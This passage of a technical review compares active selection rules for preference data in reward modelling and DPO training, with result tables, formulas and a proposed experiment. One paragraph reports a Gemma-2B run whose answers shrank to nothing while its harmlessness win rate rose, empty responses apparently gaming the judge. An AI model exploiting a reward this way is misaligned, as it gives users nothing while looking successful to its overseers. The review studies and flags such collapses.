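| Random | 2 | 4.52 / 3.56 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | 4 | 4.75 / 3.81 | +0.287 | +0.036 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 / 1.61 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 / 2.92 | +0.100 | +0.137 |
| Infomax | 2 | 3.67 / 3.16 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.86 / 4.58 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 / 4.68 | +0.230 | +0.016 |
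| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 / 1.97 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 / 2.11 | +0.339 | +0.120 |

Infomax produced about as good a reward model as random choice but a clearly worse policy. It led random choice by 0.019 on RewardBench 2, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant, but its policy gain was 0.030 lower, which exceeds their threshold of 0.008 for policies. Infomax mostly picked responses from small, old models, whose quality is hard to predict. Even its preferred responses scored lower on average than a randomly chosen response. A reward model can learn from comparing two mediocre answers, whereas DPO trains the policy to write the better of the two, even if that answer is mediocre.

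DeltaQwen gave the best policy without using any labels, but by far the worst reward model. A reward model trained only on responses from the same two models may learn to recognise the larger one's style instead of quality. DeltaQwen's lead as DPO training data comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where scores vary far more than on the other benchmarks. On the other three, DRTS is slightly ahead.

Apart from one unusual dataset, DeltaQwen, better data for a reward model was usually better data for DPO as well, so the conflict these two datasets suggest isn't general. Melikidze and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two gains, but the rank correlation calculated from their scores is about 0.2 over all ten datasets and about 0.67 without DeltaQwen. The same calculation for three larger prompt collections gives 0.1 to 0.4 with DeltaQwen and 0.5 to 0.85 without it.

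DeltaUCB and DRTS did well for both uses, though the table makes them look better than they are. Over five random seeds, DeltaUCB's average gains were +0.282 for the reward model and +0.101 for the policy, and DRTS's were +0.277 and +0.114. By these figures, both rules more than double the policy gain of random choice, but their reward models are no better than those from random choice. Melikidze and colleagues also tuned the ensemble separately for each use, so the two gains in a table row may come from different datasets. This affects four of the five rules that use the ensemble; for the fifth, Infomax, the same settings were best for both uses.

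### Why the large-gap rules helped DPO

The average gap between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses may explain these results. Rules with a larger gap tend to produce a larger policy gain, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 across the nine rules. For the reward-model gain, the correlation is about 0.6. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, which tend to pair two strong answers, have average gaps of less than 0.3 points.

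A second experiment is more convincing because it keeps the rule fixed and varies the pool of models. DRTS gave a policy gain of 0.112 with all 30 models in the pool, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and 0.017 with only the 15 largest. DRTS evidently needs bad responses to choose from. That is a problem for loops like ActiveDPO's, where one policy generates all the candidates and their quality varies much less.

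Active selection also saved more labels for DPO than for reward models. With DeltaUCB or DRTS, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better policy than 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match a full dataset built without active selection.

The benefit of selection also depends on the loss function. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the policy training with IPO and SimPO, which are related to DPO but use different losses. DRTS's lead over random selection was 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, where the standard deviation between seeds was also 0.015. Random pairs with SimPO gave a gain of 0.166, more than any rule achieved with DPO, so a developer using random pairs and DPO would have gained more by switching to SimPO than by changing the selection rule.

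DeltaUCB and DRTS choose pairs with a separate ensemble, which is the most important detail for Lin and colleagues' argument. Neither rule uses the implicit reward of the policy that DPO trains, yet both improved that policy a great deal, so selection through the policy is clearly not required. It might do better still, but the comparison doesn't include ActiveDPO, which selects that way.

Melikidze and colleagues never used their reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning, so their study can't measure transfer loss. They did find a similar loss without reinforcement learning. A Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the judge they chose. But when they used the Skywork model's scores as labels in early experiments, the DPO policies became significantly worse, so they kept the judge. They give no figures for this, but it shows that a more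 accurate source of reward doesn't always lead to a better DPO policy.

### When random selection wins

Oh and colleagues compared APL with random selection in online DPO, drawing candidates from a single policy. They used four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and prompts covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Six judges supplied labels: a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against its starting point and the change in its accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

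The comparison covered 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three seeds each. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge, and APL had the higher rate in the other 10. The table gives some of the more extreme results.

| Task | Judge | Model | Win rate, random / APL | Change in test accuracy (points), random / APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
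| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% / 75.9% | −9.55 / +0.06 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% / 66.4% | +0.48 / +0.71 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% / 72.0% | −1.56 / −0.36 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% / 49.0% | +0.09 / +0.05 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% / 43.9% | +1.11 / −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0% / 56.0% | −9.63 / −9.40 |

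Losses of nine points or more are a sign of collapse. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%, possibly because empty responses are harmless. This run would look successful if only its win rate were reported.

Oh and colleagues think APL's clearest benefit is that it prevents such collapses. On harmlessness prompts, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 points with the Beaver judge and 12.35 with DeBERTa under random selection, and almost nothing under APL. But the 9.55-point loss has a standard deviation of 15.9, about what one collapse in three seeds would produce. On UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B collapsed under both methods. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only under APL. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations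 under random selection and in three under APL. APL may have a real advantage here, but the evidence comes from only a handful of runs.

APL also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training compared with 9 seconds. Three minutes on one GPU is cheap compared with a batch of labels from human experts, but expensive compared with labels from a small reward model, so whether the extra time matters depends on the annotator.

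The result is not conclusive evidence against active selection. Oh and colleagues tested only one acquisition rule, APL, in a version that first filters prompts by entropy, a step Muldrew and colleagues had found to add little. APL also lacks a way to avoid repetition, which is ActiveDPO's main addition. Each task had 10,000 examples, whereas Muldrew and colleagues found their gains with a few hundred labels, and careful selection should matter less as labels become plentiful. Oh and colleagues leave open what happens with models of 70 billion parameters or more, but they expect that stronger pretrained models may leave even less for selection to improve.

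### Large gaps or small gaps

APL and the two delta rules prefer pairs with a large reward gap, while the rule of Kveton and colleagues favours near-ties. Three other studies of data selection for DPO don't resolve the disagreement. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs with the smallest gap, which they consider the hardest. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, argue for keeping those with the largest. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts instead of pairs, favouring those whose responses vary in quality.

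Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "gap". After labelling, the gap is positive if the preferred response has the higher reward and negative if it has the lower one. Before labelling, only the size of the gap is known.

| Method | What it selects | Reward that measures the gap | Labels already known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APL | Largest absolute gap | Implicit reward of the policy in training | No |
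| DeltaUCB and DRTS | Largest plausible gap | Separate ensemble, updated every round | No |
| Qi and colleagues | Lowest signed gap | Implicit reward of another, already aligned model | Yes |
| Deng and colleagues | Highest signed gap | External reward model and the implicit reward of a small DPO model, combined | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts with varied preferences | External reward model | Not needed |

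Deng and colleagues compared pairs with positive, near-zero and negative gaps. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO separately on 2,000 pairs from each group and used GPT-4 to judge the results. They call their own method BeeS.

| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| External reward, most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
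| External reward, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| External reward, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit reward, most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit reward, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit reward, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Near-ties did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, and pairs with strongly negative gaps did far worse. Selecting pairs with large positive gaps usually helped, but neither reward was reliable on its own. The implicit reward failed on Reddit summaries, and the external reward did slightly worse than random selection on dialogue.

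BeeS therefore combines them. It converts each gap into a probability that the label is right, then multiplies the evidence as if the two sources were independent:

$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

If both sources give 0.9, the combined probability is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5, and the pair drops down the ranking. The combined probability would be too extreme if the sources shared the same errors, but the implicit and external reward gaps were only weakly correlated.

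These results count against the argument behind APL, which values labels that contradict a confident prediction. A contradiction may also mean that the label is wrong. Suppose the implicit reward ranks 90% of the pairs with large gaps correctly, and the annotator makes independent errors on 10% of them. Then 9% of the labels contradict the prediction because the prediction was wrong, and another 9% because the annotator was. Half of the contradictions are annotation errors, and DPO gives them the highest weight. A large gap is a good reason to request a label only if the reward that measures it is usually right. That may be why selecting large gaps worked for DeltaUCB, which uses features from a strong reward model, but did not work consistently for APL.

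Qi and colleagues report results that seem to contradict this. They measure gaps with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that has already gone through several rounds of DPO, sort the pairs in ascending order and keep the lowest 10%. Since the gaps are signed, pairs that the model ranks opposite to their label come first. If these make up more than a tenth of the data, which is likely given how inaccurate implicit rewards can be, all the selected pairs are of this kind, which did the most damage in the experiment by Deng and colleagues.

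Their theoretical argument doesn't cover this case. It assumes that gaps are zero or positive, and shows that the DPO gradient has its largest weight at a gap of zero under that assumption. It also describes the gradient for the model that selects the pairs, while a different model trains on them. The model being trained starts with its implicit rewards at zero, so every pair begins with the same weight.

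Even so, across four datasets, DPO on the selected tenth raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.9 to 1.3 points more than DPO on a random tenth. This win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The differences are small, and Qi and colleagues do not report variation between runs in their main results. The selecting models may also explain some of the conflict. Deng and colleagues measured implicit gaps with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on only 2,000 pairs, and they selected a more extreme 3% of UltraFeedback.

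A selection rule should have to beat a random subset of the same size, not only the full dataset. All three studies emphasise that a small selected subset can beat the full dataset, but a random subset sometimes does so too. In the table above, 2,000 random pairs beat the full dataset on two of the three tasks. Qi and colleagues found that a random tenth of the Skywork data gave a win rate of 19.6%, compared with 18.1% for all of it.

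### Variation among a prompt's responses

The method of Guo and colleagues is closer to active learning, since a developer can apply it before buying any labels. For each prompt, the policy writes five responses, and an external reward model predicts the probability that each one beats each of the others. Preference variance is the variance of these probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big) - \tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

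Suppose one of the five responses scores 3 points lower than the other four, which all score the same. The variance is 0.08. If instead three responses score 3 points lower than the other two, the variance is 0.12. The largest gap is 3 for both prompts, so a rule based on the largest gap would rank them equally.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of the preference variance under the policy's implicit reward. An eightfold drop in variance halves this limit. The theorem can't describe the first step of ordinary DPO, when the implicit rewards and the preference variance are all zero but annotators' labels still produce a gradient. The variation in annotators' preferences limits that gradient, and an external reward model can estimate this variation. So the practical rule makes more sense than the theorem at the start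 of training.

In one study, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat training on the half with the largest reward gap, with win rates 1 to 2 points higher across two datasets and three sizes of reward model. This isn't evidence for preferring small gaps. In the study's first set of experiments, which compared high-variance prompts with random ones, each prompt's training pair consisted of its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, the pair with the largest gap for that prompt.

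They also trained on the tenth of UltraFeedback with the highest variance and got a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset. They present this as a saving in human annotation, but UltraFeedback's labels come from an automatic judge, and Qi and colleagues list the dataset as synthetic. The comparison also doesn't include a random tenth of the dataset.

On balance, the evidence favours training a DPO policy on pairs with large reward gaps, provided that the reward used to measure them is reliable. Near-ties can still be useful when the goal is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, as it is for Zhao and Jun.

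The studies also suggest that different models can share labels. Deng and colleagues found that implicit gaps from 1B and 3B models were strongly correlated. A tenth of the data, selected with the help of the 3B model, gave better results than the full dataset for Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, although the 14B model gained only slightly on the length-controlled measure.

### The missing experiment

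Researchers would have to test each kind of selection with each kind of training to find out whether DPO needs labels chosen using the policy. Existing studies cover three of these four combinations.

| | Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Policy trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate reward model selects** | Das; Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues; the APO baseline of Lin and colleagues |
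| **Implicit reward selects** | None of these studies | Muldrew and colleagues; Lin and colleagues; Oh and colleagues |

The cells can't be compared with one another because their studies use different models, prompts and annotators. Qi and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. They selected data by implicit reward and used it to train both a reward model and a DPO policy, but the labels already existed and they didn't run reinforcement learning. Compared with a random tenth of the data, their selection improved the reward model on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points on RewardBench, so labels chosen by implicit reward can evidently help a separate reward model too.

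They note that their tenth of the data performs better relative to the full dataset in DPO than in reward modelling, and attribute this to having selected it by DPO's implicit reward. But Melikidze and colleagues also found that DPO needed far fewer pairs than a reward model when they used DeltaUCB and DRTS, which don't select by the implicit reward. A small subset may therefore look better in DPO whether or not it was selected by the implicit reward.

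A full experiment could compare three acquisition rules: ActiveDPO's, a good rule for a separate reward model such as DeltaUCB, and random choice. Each rule would collect the same number of labels from the same annotator, using the same prompts and pool of responses. Researchers would then train two policies on each set of labels, one with DPO and one with a reward model and PPO, starting from fresh copies of the same model, for a total of six policies per seed.

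Let $V(s,t)$ be the value of the policy that results from selection rule $s$ and training method $t$. The quantity of interest is

$$\big[V(\text{implicit},\text{DPO})-V(\text{separate},\text{DPO})\big]-\big[V(\text{implicit},\text{PPO})-V(\text{separate},\text{PPO})\big].$$

If ActiveDPO's labels add 0.03 to the policy value with both DPO and PPO, the difference between the two gains is zero, and ActiveDPO has a better acquisition rule that developers could use in either pipeline. If its labels add 0.03 with DPO and nothing with PPO, the difference is 0.03, and the match between selection and training matters. Comparing DeltaUCB's advantage over random selection under best-of-N with its advantage under PPO would also give a rough estimate of transfer loss.

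Calculating the policy value requires the annotator's own reward, but a judge from a different model family, or preferably a group of people, should also compare the policies. Tests of general ability would catch policies that win by writing nothing.

The experiment would also need several seeds. In Melikidze and colleagues' repeated runs, the average policy score had a standard deviation of 0.006. If all four policies in the formula varied that much independently, five seeds would give the difference a standard error of about 0.005, small enough to detect an effect of about 0.011. PPO probably varies more than DPO, so five seeds may not be enough.
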